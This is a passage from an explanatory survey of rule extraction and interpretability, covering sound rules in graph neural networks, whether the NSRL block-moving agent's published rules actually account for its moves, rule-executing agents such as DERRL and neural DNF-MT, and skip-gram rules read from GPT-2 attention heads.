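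Soundness is a strict standard here because a counterexample may need far more facts about one object than any real graph contains. An unsound rule may therefore still describe the network on all realistic data. The researchers list looser definitions of soundness as future work.

Their simplest remedy is to set all negative weights to zero after each step of training. Adding facts can then raise a score but never lower it. To check whether a rule is sound, one can run the network on small datasets that just meet the rule's condition. If the network makes the rule's prediction on all of them, it will do so wherever the condition holds. On a dataset built from symmetric relations, this remedy raised accuracy from 98.95% to 100%, and all the rules used to create the data became sound. On NELL-995 v1, it raised accuracy from 60.4% to 91.9%.

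The remedy fails when the data contain exceptions. Some datasets included rules of the form "if R(x, y) and y has no S, then T(x, y)", where a new fact should cancel the conclusion. A network without negative weights cannot learn this. The researchers therefore also tried a milder method that sets only the smallest weights to zero, positive or negative, until new facts can no longer lower the scores for a chosen share of the predicates. On one dataset that mixed simple rules with exceptions, the results were:

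| Restriction during training | Accuracy | Simple rules in the data that became sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 0% |
| Small weights removed, over 25% of predicates protected | 71.1% | 8% |
| Small weights removed, over 50% of predicates protected | 69.6% | 30% |
| All negative weights removed | 66.9% | 52% |

Here each gain in sound rules came with a loss of accuracy. How much accuracy a model loses in exchange for exact rules therefore depends on the patterns in the data.

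### Sound rules that make no sense

Morris and Horrocks applied the ban on negative weights to graph neural networks that average over an object's neighbours, and proved that very few rules can be sound for these networks. For example, a rule might state that anyone with a colleague who is a professor works at a university. If a person has one colleague who is a professor and a thousand about whom nothing is known, the professor hardly affects the average. For the rule to be sound, the network must still predict that this person works at a university, so it would also predict this for someone whose colleagues include no professor. The more general rule that anyone with a colleague works at a university would then be sound too.

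The theorem extends this to a broad class of rules. If a rule in this class is sound, simpler sound rules already cover it. These check only the object's own properties and whether it has a neighbour through a given kind of relation. The theorem covers only plain averages, and attention in a graph neural network computes a weighted average. Softmax still gives each of the thousand colleagues some weight, so enough of them could probably make the professor's effect on the average negligible.

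Morris and Horrocks explain predictions that the simple rules miss by describing the object's surroundings in full, including how many neighbours it has for each relation. On LUBM, an artificial dataset about universities, these descriptions averaged 25 conditions. Using a simple sound rule wherever one existed reduced the average to 11.

Some of the simple rules for LUBM were sensible, such as "research assistants are graduate students", but others were not. One network had learned that anybody who advises someone is an associate professor. According to another rule, anything that is a department, is an undergraduate and advises someone is a full professor. Nothing in the data is both a department and an undergraduate, so training presumably never corrected this rule.

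The strangest rule had no condition, so it classified everything as a publication. Morris and Horrocks trace it to the LUBM data, in which publications have no incoming links. These networks collect information along incoming links, so the network learned to predict "publication" for an object about which it receives no information. Because negative weights are banned, receiving information about an object can't lower its "publication" score, so the network also classifies professors and departments as publications.

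The rule describes the network correctly on every dataset, though it is useless as a statement about universities. It also reveals a fault that was hard to see from overall accuracy, because these networks still classified 91.5% of the LUBM test facts correctly. A developer who reads the rule knows what to repair, for example by letting information flow along links in both directions. Someone who published only the sensible rules would have kept the one about research assistants and left out the evidence of the fault.

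## How a reinforcement-learning agent turns path attention into moves

Neural-LP and its successors answer questions about a fixed set of facts. The block-moving network of Ma and colleagues, NSRL (Neural Symbolic Reinforcement Learning), chooses moves, and each move changes the facts it works with next. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts itself to collect more of them. The total reward from one attempt is called the agent's return.

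NSRL extends Yang and Song's method, NLIL, to reinforcement learning. It scores paths with the same formula, but its attention weights change with the situation, and another trained network turns the path scores into moves.

### From a scene to a move

The block tasks come from Jiang and Luo (2019), in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*. In one of their examples, blocks a, b and c stand in a column with c on top, and d stands on the floor beside them. The facts are On(c, b), On(b, a), On(a, floor), On(d, floor), Top(c) and Top(d). NSRL gets from such facts to a move in five stages:

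1. The agent stores each predicate as a matrix, with 5 × 5 entries for four blocks and the floor. Top is a property of a single block, so the rules write it as Top(X, X).
2. Transformers read the matrices for the whole scene and produce the predicate attention for up to four steps, with the output of each step feeding into the next. Another transformer reads the outputs of all the steps and produces the path attention.
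3. The agent combines the weights and the matrices into κ, the matrix of path scores. The path On, On, On leads from c through b and a to the floor, so its confidence goes into the entry for c and the floor.
4. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a basic neural network made of layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, converts κ into a matrix of action values.
5. The agent chooses a move. It can take the one with the highest value, or apply softmax to the values and draw a move at random with the resulting probabilities.

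The formula for the fourth stage is

Q(S, Act_a(x, x′)) = v_xᵀ MLP_a(κ) v_x′

Here S is the current state, Act_a is an action predicate such as Move, and v_x and v_x′ are again the one-hot vectors of the two objects. Q estimates the return the agent can expect if it takes this action now and acts well afterwards. Each action predicate has its own MLP, so the experiments need only one, since Move is their only action predicate.

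In the block tasks, the facts are available from the start. Ma and colleagues also use a video game in which the agent sees only images, so they assume a pre-trained "oracle" that can tell whether any given fact holds in an image. They leave learning predicates from images to future work.

The second stage makes NSRL's rules harder to interpret than those of earlier path models. Neural-LP's weights depend only on the target relation, whereas NSRL's depend on the whole scene, so a rule could, for example, have a confidence of 0.6 before a move and 0.1 after it. Ma and colleagues do not report which scenes they used to calculate their published rules, or whether they averaged over many. In the survey *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) nevertheless class NSRL's explanations as "global", meaning that they describe the model's general behaviour. That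 would be accurate only if the important weights stayed similar from scene to scene.

The fourth stage has no counterpart in Neural-LP, where the entry in κ is the final score. An MLP can have negative weights, so a higher path score can lower the value of a move. The formula also gives the MLP the whole matrix, so the path score for one pair of blocks could affect the value of moving another pair.

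Training adjusts the transformers and the MLP together. In the video game, each update moves the estimate Q towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The block tasks use PPO, a standard method that makes actions more likely if they led to better returns than expected. Neither method gives a reward for concentrating the attention weights on a single relation at each step.

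*Differentiable Logic Machines* (2021), which describes another agent for the same block tasks, points out that there is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce a readable solution, even when the network solves the task. The agent's designers therefore add noise to the weights during training and gradually sharpen the softmax, which pushes each choice towards a single predicate. After training, they keep only the top predicate for each choice and run the resulting logic program instead of the network. Ma and colleagues describe no such steps for NSRL, where the trained network still makes the decisions.

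### A key and a door

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a man explores rooms full of ladders and traps. In the first room he has to fetch a key for 100 points and then open a door for another 300. According to *SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), the best solution takes more than 200 joystick actions, and a standard deep-learning agent often scores 0.

Ma and colleagues divided the work between two levels. The upper level chooses a task, such as going to the key, and the lower level works the joystick to carry it out. NSRL is only the upper level, and it chooses among six locations that people defined in advance: the key, the door, three ladders and a spot beside some rotating skulls. Five predicates describe the state: where the man is, what he has, what he lacks, which locations a path connects, and which key opens which door.

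They compared three agents that differ only in the upper level, and estimated the average return from eight runs:

| Agent | How it chooses tasks | Knowledge from experts | Steps to reach 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDRL | a symbolic planner | 6 locations, 5 predicates, a model of what each task changes | about 1.5 million |
| NSRL | path attention and an MLP | 6 locations, 6 predicates (including Move) | about 1.8 million |
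| HDQN | an ordinary neural network | none listed | about 1.8 million |

Ma and colleagues attribute the extra 0.3 million steps to random exploration, which NSRL and HDQN need and a planner can largely avoid. They argue that NSRL will scale better than SDRL because writing a model of what each task changes is much harder than adding another predicate. This seems right for complicated environments, though they tested only one room.

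The comparison with HDQN is more informative about the value of the logic. HDQN uses no predicates in its upper level and learned just as fast, so NSRL's success in this room is not evidence that reasoning over paths helped it. HDQN did worse in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, where it could not reliably reach 400 points even after about 2.5 million steps. They suspected that their tasks were easier to learn than the ones HDQN used. Ma and colleagues gave HDQN a task framework similar to SDRL's, which may be why it did better in their experiments.

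### Four blocks in training, seven in the test

The agent has three block tasks. In STACK, it builds a single column from blocks on the floor. In UNSTACK, it takes a column apart and puts every block on the floor. In ON, it has to put one particular block on another, starting from a column with the block it must move at the bottom.

An agent loses 0.02 for each step and gains 1 for finishing, and an attempt ends after 50 steps. Taking apart a column of four blocks requires three moves, so the best possible return is 1 − 3 × 0.02 = 0.94. A failed attempt scores about −1. Ma and colleagues trained the agents with four blocks at a time, varying which four of the seven lettered blocks they used.

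NSRL had three rivals. Jiang and Luo's NLRL learns weights for rules that it generates from human-designed templates. NLM has an architecture modelled on logical reasoning but offers no readable rules, and the third is a plain MLP. These are average returns over 1,000 attempts:

| Task | NSRL | NLRL | NLM | Plain MLP | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSTACK, 4 blocks | 0.939 | 0.935 | −0.773 | 0.934 | 0.940 |
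| UNSTACK, 7 blocks | 0.864 | 0.855 | −0.980 | 0.762 | 0.880 |
| STACK, 4 blocks | 0.940 | 0.889 | 0.129 | 0.937 | 0.940 |
| STACK, 7 blocks | 0.826 | 0.791 | −0.912 | −0.923 | 0.880 |
| ON, 4 blocks | 0.917 | 0.913 | −0.823 | 0.512 | 0.920 |
| ON, 7 blocks | 0.798 | 0.839 | −0.980 | −0.980 | 0.860 |

NSRL learned to handle more blocks than it had trained with. Its weakest result, on ON with seven blocks, is 0.062 below the optimum, or about three wasted moves per attempt. NLRL did better there and slightly worse on the other two tasks. The paper's text gives NSRL's lead on UNSTACK as about 0.05 in training and 0.1 in the tests, but the reported returns show leads of only 0.004 and at most 0.01.

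NLM's very low scores probably reflect how it was trained here more than what it can do. Dong, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Logic Machines*, tested it on a harder version of Blocks World, where the agent has to copy a target arrangement. After training on progressively larger problems, NLM succeeded in every test with 10 and with 50 blocks.

Coping with extra blocks does not by itself show that an agent follows rules. The plain MLP scored 0.762 on UNSTACK with seven blocks, although nothing in it resembles logic. A similar MLP failed this test in Jiang and Luo's original experiments, with a return of −0.980. The more varied training in the newer experiment may explain the difference. The newer MLP still failed when the blocks started in two columns, so it had not learned the task in general.

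Unlike NSRL, NLRL has no trained layer between its rules and its moves. If the scores that the rules give to all the moves add up to at least 1, each move's probability is its share of the total. If they add up to less, each move's probability is its score plus an equal share of the shortfall. Jiang and Luo chose this formula because, if probabilities were always shares of the total, the agent could keep all its rule weights low as long as the right moves scored higher than the others.

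For STACK, the main rule they extracted moves a free block from the floor to the top of a column at least two blocks high. They note that the rules do not cover the case where every block is on the floor, so the agent has to move at random. Every training attempt at STACK begins in that position. Here, the printed rules show a weakness in the agent itself, because its moves depend directly on them.

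### Seven rules chosen by hand

Ma and colleagues multiplied NSRL's attention weights to get rule confidences, as in the uncle network. This calculation stops at κ, so it leaves out the MLP. They then hand-picked some of the rules with the highest weights.

They published five rules for Blocks World:

1. If the goal is to have X on Y, move X onto Y.
2. If X is at the top of a column and stands on Y, which stands on Z, move X onto Z.
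3. If X is on Y, Y is on Z and Z is on M, move X onto M.
4. If X and Y are both at the top of a column and the goal is to have X on Y, move X onto Y.
5. If X is on Y, Y is on Z and the goal is to have Y on X, move X onto Z.

The other two are for Montezuma's Revenge:

6. If the man does not have the key, go to the key.
7. If the man has the key and the key opens the door, go to the door.

Rules 1, 4 and 5 must come from the ON task, because the other two block tasks have no predicate for the goal. The original form of rule 5 uses all four steps. It contains On(X, Y) twice because the path goes from X to Y, back to X along the goal relation, and then through Y again to Z. Rules 6 and 7 select a task for the lower level and do not explain individual joystick movements.

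Many other rules were possible. The three predicates that describe the state in ON can form 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 chains of up to four steps, and the five in the video game can form 780. Ma and colleagues give no confidences for the rules they printed, so readers cannot tell whether a rule had a confidence of 0.5 or 0.05, or how many higher-ranked rules were left out.

Rule 7 also makes sense partly because of the designers. Ma and colleagues introduced the predicate KeyToDoor to tell the agent that a key matters for opening a door, and they say this makes the learned rule easier to interpret. The network therefore did not have to discover this fact, though it may well have learned to use it.

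### The case for calling NSRL interpretable

Ma and colleagues have some grounds for classing NSRL as interpretable by design. The network itself computes with named relations, whereas many other methods train a second model to explain the first. NSRL also doesn't need hand-written rule templates, which NLRL requires. It used less time and memory than NLRL, with 1.2 hours of inference time against 5.4 and 2.7 GB of memory against 7.3.

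They make a modest claim about the rules. They call NSRL "arguably more interpretable" than the plain MLP and NLM, and concede that the rules "are not always true", but they think the rules provide "a certain interpretation for why an action is chosen". These seven rules give a better first idea of what the agent might be attending to than the plain MLP, which provides no rules.

Ma and colleagues count a method as interpretable if it can present the logical rules it learned in training, and their comparison follows largely from that definition. NSRL meets this condition whether or not its rules match what the agent does, and the other two methods do not meet it. Ma and colleagues measured returns, inference time and memory, but reported no measure of faithfulness, such as how often the agent's moves agree with the rules or whether changing the weights behind a rule changes the moves. This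 was not unusual at the time. Lyu and colleagues call interpretability "a qualitative metric" and demonstrate it with figures that readers can inspect, although in SDRL the planner's plan does decide which tasks the agent attempts.

Not all later researchers have accepted the label. *Deduction with Induction*, by Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, describes NSRL's rules as a "post-hoc explanation" that helps people understand a trained model but plays no part in its decisions. Their own agent, HRL-ID, has the same attention, path scores and MLP, but it uses the extracted rules during training. At each decision it checks its rules in order and selects the task given by the first one whose conditions hold. If no rule applies, it uses the network's choice or explores at random. HRL-ID learned faster than NSRL to fetch the key in Montezuma's Revenge.

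When one of HRL-ID's rules applies, it is the reason for the agent's choice, even if the rule makes little sense. In a kangaroo game, for example, one published rule sends the kangaroo to the middle apple if it has the lower ladder and a path leads from that ladder to the middle ladder. This may be a misprint, since the kangaroo cannot carry a ladder and the path ends at a ladder, not the apple. Baugh, Dickens and Russo went further with an agent called neural DNF-MT, designed so that the trained model translates directly into a logic program.

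NSRL's rules have no such role, so their value as explanations depends on how well they describe the network's choices. Ma and colleagues make one claim specific enough to check: in the ON task, the agent is most likely to move X onto Y if the current state satisfies rule 1 or rule 4. They give no figures to support it.

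## Whether the agent's published rules account for its moves

Ma and colleagues published enough detail to check their agent's rules by hand. A reader can take a position from Blocks World, work out which moves the rules recommend, and compare them with the moves an agent must make to succeed. The paper gives no link to released code that would allow measurements of the trained network, so the conclusions from this check are inferred from the paper's equations and average returns.

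The check assumes that the agent has only the predicates listed in the paper (On, Top and, in the ON task, GoalOn) and that a path can follow On only downward, from a block to whatever it stands on. It uses the rule for valid moves stated in *Neural Logic Machines*, which requires that nothing stand on the block being moved and that the target be the ground or a block with nothing on it. An invalid move changes nothing and carries a penalty of 0.02, like any other step.

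### Unstacking four blocks

Suppose p stands on q, q on r, r on s, and s on the floor. The agent has to put every block on the floor, and its only valid first move is putting p there. Only two of the five published Blocks World rules can apply, because the other three need a goal predicate that this task lacks. Rule 2 moves a top block onto the object two places below it, and rule 3 moves any block onto the object three places below it.

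| Position | Moves that rules 2 and 3 derive | Right move |
|---|---|---|
| p on q on r on s | Move(p, r), Move(p, s), Move(q, floor), all invalid | Move(p, floor) |
| p on the floor; q on r on s | Move(q, floor), and Move(q, s), which is invalid | Move(q, floor) |
| p and q on the floor; r on s | Move(r, floor) | Move(r, floor) |

The rules include the right move in the second and third positions, but an agent that followed only the rules would never reach those positions. It would keep trying invalid moves in the first position until the attempt failed. The real agent's average return is within 0.001 of the optimum, so it almost always makes the right first move.

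NSRL could have learned a rule for this move. The path from p to the floor has four On steps, exactly the agent's limit:

Move(X, W) ← On(X, Y) ∧ On(Y, Z) ∧ On(Z, V) ∧ On(V, W)

Ma and colleagues picked the rules on their list by hand, so the missing rule may still be in the attention weights.

None of the three rules mentions the floor, so they are still a strange way to describe unstacking. Rule 2 puts the top block of a column on the floor only if the column has two blocks, rule 3 only if it has three, and the unpublished rule only if it has four. In a taller column, each rule would put the top block onto a block that already has something on it. Something other than the rules must therefore determine which rule applies in which position.

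### A column taller than the longest path

With five blocks, hand selection can no longer explain the gap. The path from the top block to the floor takes five steps, one more than the agent can follow, so the entry for this pair in κ, the matrix of path scores, is zero whatever the attention weights are. No path rule the agent can represent derives the right first move. Yet Ma and colleagues report an average return of 0.919 with five blocks, against an optimum of 0.920. The difference is equivalent to about one wasted step in every 20 attempts.

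With seven blocks, the published rules likewise cannot account for the first three of the six necessary moves, yet the agent wastes less than one step per attempt on average.

This result would hold even if On worked in both directions. Paths could then go up the column as well as down, but the shortest route from the top of five blocks to the floor would still have five links.

A score of zero alone cannot tell the agent which move is right. Five blocks and the floor form 36 ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself, and 21 of these pairs have a score of zero. If the MLP, the trained network that turns path scores into action values, valued each move using only that pair's score, it would give all 21 moves the same value. Twenty of them are invalid, so the agent would typically waste a dozen steps or more before moving the first block. The MLP must therefore be using the scores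 of other pairs, or the agent gets the information in some way that the paper does not describe.

One possible source is the predicate Top. The path Top(p, p) leads from p to itself, so in this column the entry for p and p is positive, while the corresponding entry for every other block is zero. An MLP that reads the whole matrix could learn to move a block to the floor if this entry is positive and the block is not there yet. That strategy works for a column of any height. But the path rule for this entry is

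Move(X, X) ← Top(X, X)

which recommends moving a block onto itself. Anyone choosing rules for a paper would discard it, although it may be the evidence the agent uses.

### Stacking blocks that no path connects

In the STACK task, every block starts on the floor. Each block has a path to the floor and a path to itself through Top. But the floor stands on nothing, so no path continues from there to a second block. Every entry in κ for two different blocks is therefore zero, so no path rule can derive the first move.

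The same is true of the later moves. In a solution without wasted steps, each move takes a block from the floor and puts it on another block, and every path from a block on the floor ends at the floor or at the block itself. Once a is on b, following rule 2 would move a back to the floor and undo the agent's work. The published list does not label the rules by task, so rule 2 may not be meant for STACK, but in that case the list has no rule for STACK.

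With four blocks, the agent's average return on STACK equals the optimum to three decimal places. But in almost every attempt, it makes three moves that no path rule could have produced.

The assumption about direction does matter here. Ma and colleagues list no inverse of On, but if the agent had one, a path could go from a down to the floor and up again to b, and that path would support moving a onto b.

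The MLP might also use the lack of a path as evidence. At the start of STACK, "no path leads from X to Y" is true of all 12 ways to put one block on another and false of the useless moves that put a block back on the floor. This distinction would be useful for the network to learn, but a path rule cannot express it because path rules have no "not".

### How the last layer can reverse a rule

Because an MLP can have negative weights, a path in NSRL can count against a move. Suppose that in the column of four, the path scores are 0.6 for moving p onto s and 0.1 for moving p to the floor. Take the simplest possible last layer, one that subtracts each path score from 1:

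| Move | Path score | Value after the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| p onto s | 0.6 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| p to the floor | 0.1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |

The agent moves p to the floor. It gives the lowest value to moving p onto s, the move with the best-supported path. That is correct here, because moving p onto s is invalid. But someone who ranks rules by confidence would put rule 3 first and offer it as a reason for moving p onto s, when the network has learned the opposite.

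Training does not discourage this, because the agent's reward depends only on its moves, and a path that reliably marks bad moves is as useful as one that marks good moves. A real MLP would also combine many entries, so the same path could count for a move in one position and against it in another.

The soundness theorem for Neural-LP does not apply here either, because it requires non-negative contributions. With an MLP after the path scores, no extraction threshold can guarantee that the network will choose, or even favour, the move given by a rule.

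### Rules that hold only in some positions

The best defence of the published rules is that they are partial reasons. NSRL recalculates its attention weights for each position, so when unstacking four blocks it could favour four-step paths for the first move, three-step paths for the second and two-step paths for the third. Rule 3 would then be a genuine reason for the second move and rule 2 for the third. The rules would have little weight in other positions, so their invalid recommendations there would do no harm. The published results do not exclude this for columns of four.

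But if the defence is right, the printed rules omit their most important condition, which is when they apply. An accurate version of rule 3 would have to begin with something like "if the column has three blocks". The agent uses transformers with two layers and four attention heads to determine this from all the facts in the position, and Ma and colleagues give no rules for how they do it. The explanation of a move would then include a readable rule, but not how the agent selected it.

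The attention weights can also pass information to the MLP that has little to do with the path they belong to. For example, the score for the path from a block to the floor could be 0.2 when no blocks are stacked and 0.7 when two are. The MLP could use this score to measure progress on the task, but a high score would look like support for moving the block to the floor.

The defence has much to explain in Ma and colleagues' claim that, in the ON task, moving X onto Y is the most likely action whenever rule 1 or rule 4 holds. Rule 1 requires only that the goal is to have X on Y, which is true throughout every attempt. But at the start of training attempts, X is at the bottom of a column of four blocks with Y on top of X, so moving X onto Y is invalid. The only valid first move is to take the top block off the column.

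If the goal move were the agent's most likely first action, the right action would have a probability of at most one half. The agent would then waste at least one step on average, and its average return could not exceed 0.90, but the reported return is 0.917. The statement therefore cannot be true of rule 1 in every position, though it may be true near the end of an attempt.

Rule 4 fits the agent's moves better. It also requires that X and Y have nothing on top of them, which is the case just before the last move. An agent with such a high return must nearly always make the goal move at that point, but so must any other agent that solves the task efficiently, whether it uses rules or not. Agreement with rule 4 in that position is therefore only weak evidence that the agent makes the move because of the rule.

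An experiment on the trained agent could supply better evidence. Researchers would delete one path's contribution from κ, leave the attention weights and the MLP unchanged, and check whether the agent still chooses the same move. If rule 4 is the reason for the last move in ON, deleting its path should lower the value of that move, and deleting an equally large contribution elsewhere should have less effect. They would also need to delete paths in groups, because the remaining paths could make up for the loss of one. In that last position, ten paths of up to four steps lead from X to Y, since the agent can combine one GoalOn step with up to three Top steps in any order. Rules 1 and 4 are two of the ten.

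A second experiment would be to train the agent without an MLP, using the path scores directly as action values. If the calculation for STACK is right, this agent could not learn to stack blocks. Ma and colleagues report neither experiment, nor any other that removes or alters the attention or the MLP.

### Agents whose rules choose the action

Other designs avoid the problem by computing the action from explicit rules. Hazra and De Raedt (2023), in *Deep Explainable Relational Reinforcement Learning*, present an agent called DERRL that learned two rules for putting one block on another:

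move(X, Y) ← top(X), on(X, Z), isFloor(Y)

move(X, Y) ← top(X), top(Y), goal_on(X, Y)

The first rule takes a free block off another block and puts it on the floor. Unlike NSRL's published rules, it works for a column of any height. NSRL could not express it as a path rule, because no chain of relations connects X to the condition that Y is the floor.

The second rule has the same content as NSRL's rule 4, but it is part of how DERRL chooses a move, whereas for NSRL it is only a hypothesis. In DERRL, a neural network generates the rules, which stay fixed after training. The agent scores each action by how well the conditions of its best-matching rule hold, then converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, with no other trained layer in between.

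A rule in DERRL does not always determine the agent's action. In a worked example with two possible actions, the action whose rule is satisfied has a probability of 62%, and the action whose rule is not satisfied has a probability of 38%. If the agent samples its action from these probabilities, the rule explains why the first action is more likely, but not why the agent sometimes takes the second.

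When rules choose an agent's actions, a reader can also use them to predict how it will fail. Hazra and De Raedt trained Jiang and Luo's NLRL on the same task, and one of the rules it learned was to move block X onto block Y if X is free and the goal is to have X on Y. The rule does not check whether Y is free, and they point out that the agent fails when Y is underneath X. On starting positions not seen in training, NLRL averaged 0.70 and DERRL 0.97. NSRL's rule 1 checks neither block, so an agent that followed it should do even worse. NSRL's high return on its own version of the task is another sign that it does not follow rule 1.

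*Differentiable Logic Machines*, which has four authors in common with the NSRL paper, describes an agent that likewise acts on its extracted program. The agent succeeded in every test on all three block tasks. For ON, it learned

Move(a, b) ← (OnGoal(a, b) ∨ IsFloor(b)) ∧ ¬On(a, b) ∧ Top(a)

where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". A free block may go to the floor or to its goal, unless it is already there. "Or", "not" and the test for the floor are all things that a path rule cannot express. The paper also criticises the practice of reading off the rules with the highest weights. Such rules may not generalise, it argues, because the weights are usually spread over several elements.

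In the harder version of Blocks World, where the agent has to copy a target arrangement, the researchers could train a successful agent by reinforcement learning but could not get a readable program from it. They got a readable program only by training the network to imitate a working agent.

*Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) uses a neural agent only to find promising rules. Its system, NUDGE, scores each candidate rule by how closely the actions it produces match the neural agent's. It then trains weights for the selected rules, which determine the actions without the neural agent. One such rule is to go right if the agent does not have the key and the key is to its right. NUDGE still has a milder form of Neural-LP's problem. It fills each place in its program with a softmax mixture of all the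 candidates, so printing only the top rule for each place can leave out part of what determines the action.

A later system, *BlendRL* (2024), brings the neural network back into the decision. It combines the action probabilities from a set of logical rules with those from a neural policy, using weights that depend on the situation. If the neural policy has a weight of 0.7, the rules have a weight of only 0.3. The rules are readable and affect the action, but they explain only part of it.

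### How closely do extracted programs match?

*Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) measures how much performance is lost when trained agents are converted into rules. The task was to walk down a corridor with three doors. Of 32 trained agents, 26 could complete it, and 25 of these yielded a logic program that also completed it in the fewest possible steps.

Rounding caused the one failure. To produce rules, the researchers round each weight to 6, 0 or −6. In the failed case, one action had three conditions with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. Only the condition with the smallest weight was true, so the network rejected the action. After rounding, all three weights were equal, and one true condition was enough for the program to recommend the action. As a result, it recommended two actions at once.

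The conversion hurt performance more in the card game blackjack. The agent's preferred action differed from a standard reference strategy in 20.66% of situations before extraction and 27.92% after. The win rate fell from 42.2% to 40.8%. Because both versions were compared with the reference strategy and not with each other, the first two percentages show only that the program and its own network disagree in at least 7% of situations. The actual share could be much larger.

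Baugh and colleagues also obtained more direct evidence by changing the rules. They altered the corridor task so that the agent had to operate the goal like a door instead of walking into it. They then edited the logic program to match and converted it back into a network, which solved the new task in the fewest possible steps without further training. Editing NSRL's printed list would not change its agent's moves, because the agent never uses the list.

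*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) rewrites the behaviour of an ordinary trained network as a program in Prolog, a logic programming language. The task is to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. On one version, the program chose the same action as the network in 90.7% of situations and earned almost the same return, 0.950 against 0.966. On a grid four times as large, the program did slightly better than the network.

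A second experiment shows even more clearly that a program can earn high returns without making the same decisions as its network. Garrido-Merchán stopped training some networks early, extracted a program from each, and let an automatic procedure edit the programs to increase their returns. The edited programs reached the best possible return in 14 of 15 runs, but their moves differed from their networks' moves in about 31% of situations, weighted by how often the network encounters each one. Although these programs accurately explain their own moves, they are poor explanations of the networks they came from.

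Such a gap can arise because many situations allow several equally good actions, and because a program can correct its network's mistakes. So even if NSRL's rules, run as a program, earned the same return as the agent, one would still have to compare their moves position by position to see whether the rules account for the agent's moves.

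## Rules read from attention in transformer language models

The rules in path models name relations such as On and ParentOf because people supplied these relations before training. A transformer language model has no predefined relations. It reads tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks), gives each one a hidden state, and updates these states layer by layer to predict the next token. To read rules from its attention, researchers first have to find something inside the model that can serve as a predicate.

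Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, look for explicit rules that describe when the features of a sparse autoencoder become active. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce each hidden state as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. The active features often correspond to something recognisable, such as Canadian cities. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Friedman and colleagues looked for rules because they consider this method subjective and often incomplete.

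### Three kinds of rule from one attention head

An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. Friedman and colleagues describe both its input and its output in terms of features. If we ignore the small part of each hidden state that the autoencoder fails to reproduce, the activation of an output feature u is

activation(u) = max(0, Σᵢ aᵢ · Σₖ fₖ(i) · value(k))

and the attention weights aᵢ come from a softmax over the scores

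scoreᵢ = Σ_q Σₖ f_q(current token) · fₖ(i) · attn(q, k)

- i runs over the current token and all earlier ones.
- fₖ(i) is the activation of input feature k at token i, which is zero for most features.
- attn(q, k) is how strongly feature q at the current token draws attention to a token with feature k.
- value(k) is how much feature k raises or lowers u once it receives attention.

Both attn and value come from the head's trained weights and stay the same for every text, so they can support general rules. For example, suppose the current token is "speaks" and u makes "English" more likely as the next word. Let Toronto have an attn of 2 and a value of 1, Montreal an attn of 3 and a value of −0.5, and all other words 0 for both. With four other words in each text, these invented numbers give:

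| Cities in the text | Attention to Toronto | Attention to Montreal | Activation of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto once | 0.65 | none | 0.65 |
| Toronto once, Montreal once | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Toronto twice, Montreal once | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.12 |

The first row shows a **skip-gram rule**, in which an earlier token and the current one together promote an output, regardless of the tokens between them. The paper's own example covers a whole category: "[Canadian city] ... speaks → English". The second row shows an **absence rule**, "[Montreal] ... speaks ↛ English", where the crossed arrow means the pattern suppresses the output. In the third row the two rules compete, and a second mention of Toronto is enough for the first rule to outweigh the second. Friedman and colleagues call this a **counting rule**.

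Montreal suppresses the feature in two ways. It takes attention away from Toronto, which would lower the activation from 0.65 to 0.23 even if Montreal's value were zero. Montreal's negative value then brings the activation down to 0. Neither effect can occur in Neural-LP, so the proof that its strongest rules are sound does not apply to an attention head.

### The test on GPT-2 small

Friedman and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 144 attention heads. They used an existing autoencoder with 24,576 features for the heads' inputs and trained a new one with 2,048 features for each head's output. Each output feature could depend on about 604 million pairs of input features. To narrow these down, they took the 100 earlier-token features with the highest values and, for each of these, the 100 current-token features with the highest attention scores. They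 ranked these 10,000 pairs either by the weights alone or by how much a small change to each pair would affect the output feature on some training texts.

They tested 100 output features per head. For each feature, they collected the texts that activated it most and an equal number of random texts that did not activate it (100 of each according to the main text, 150 according to the appendix), and held some out for testing. A list of skip-gram rules predicted that the feature would be active if any rule matched. Precision is the share of these predictions that were right, and recall is the share of real activations that the rules predicted.

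About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. Ranking the pairs by their effect on training texts gave higher recall with fewer rules, but lower precision. Some features needed very few rules. For example, one feature in the first layer responds mainly to "If" followed later by "then". Another, which responds to texts about cars, needs a longer list, with pairs such as "vehicle ... cruise" and "truck ... seat".

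The fit was worse in later layers, even with more rules. In the first layer, an input feature usually corresponds to a particular token, so people can read the rules as patterns of words. In later layers, the input features depend on earlier rules and on feed-forward layers that the method does not describe. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder's features may also be a poor basis for rules in those layers.

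The test was fairly easy to pass because random texts seldom contain near misses, such as a text that has the right pair of words but does not activate the feature. A rule that is too broad can therefore have high precision, and competition between rules makes many of them too broad.

### What a single rule hides

One first-layer feature has the skip-gram rule "[://] ... [com]", so it seems to mark the end of a web address. It is active on an address at cnbc.com but not on one at twitter.com, because "twitter" draws attention away from "://". A more accurate description is "the end of a web address, unless it contains 'twitter'". The list of skip-gram rules can't include this exception, because the selection keeps only features that promote the output. The texts that activate the feature most won't show the exception either, since "twitter" keeps the feature from activating.

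To estimate how common such exceptions are, Friedman and colleagues took the strongest pair for each output feature and looked for a "distractor", a feature that attracts more attention and has a negative value. In different places, the paper reports that over a quarter, over a third and a majority of features have a distractor. The lower figures accompany statements about the first layer, and distractors become more common in later layers, which may explain part of the difference.

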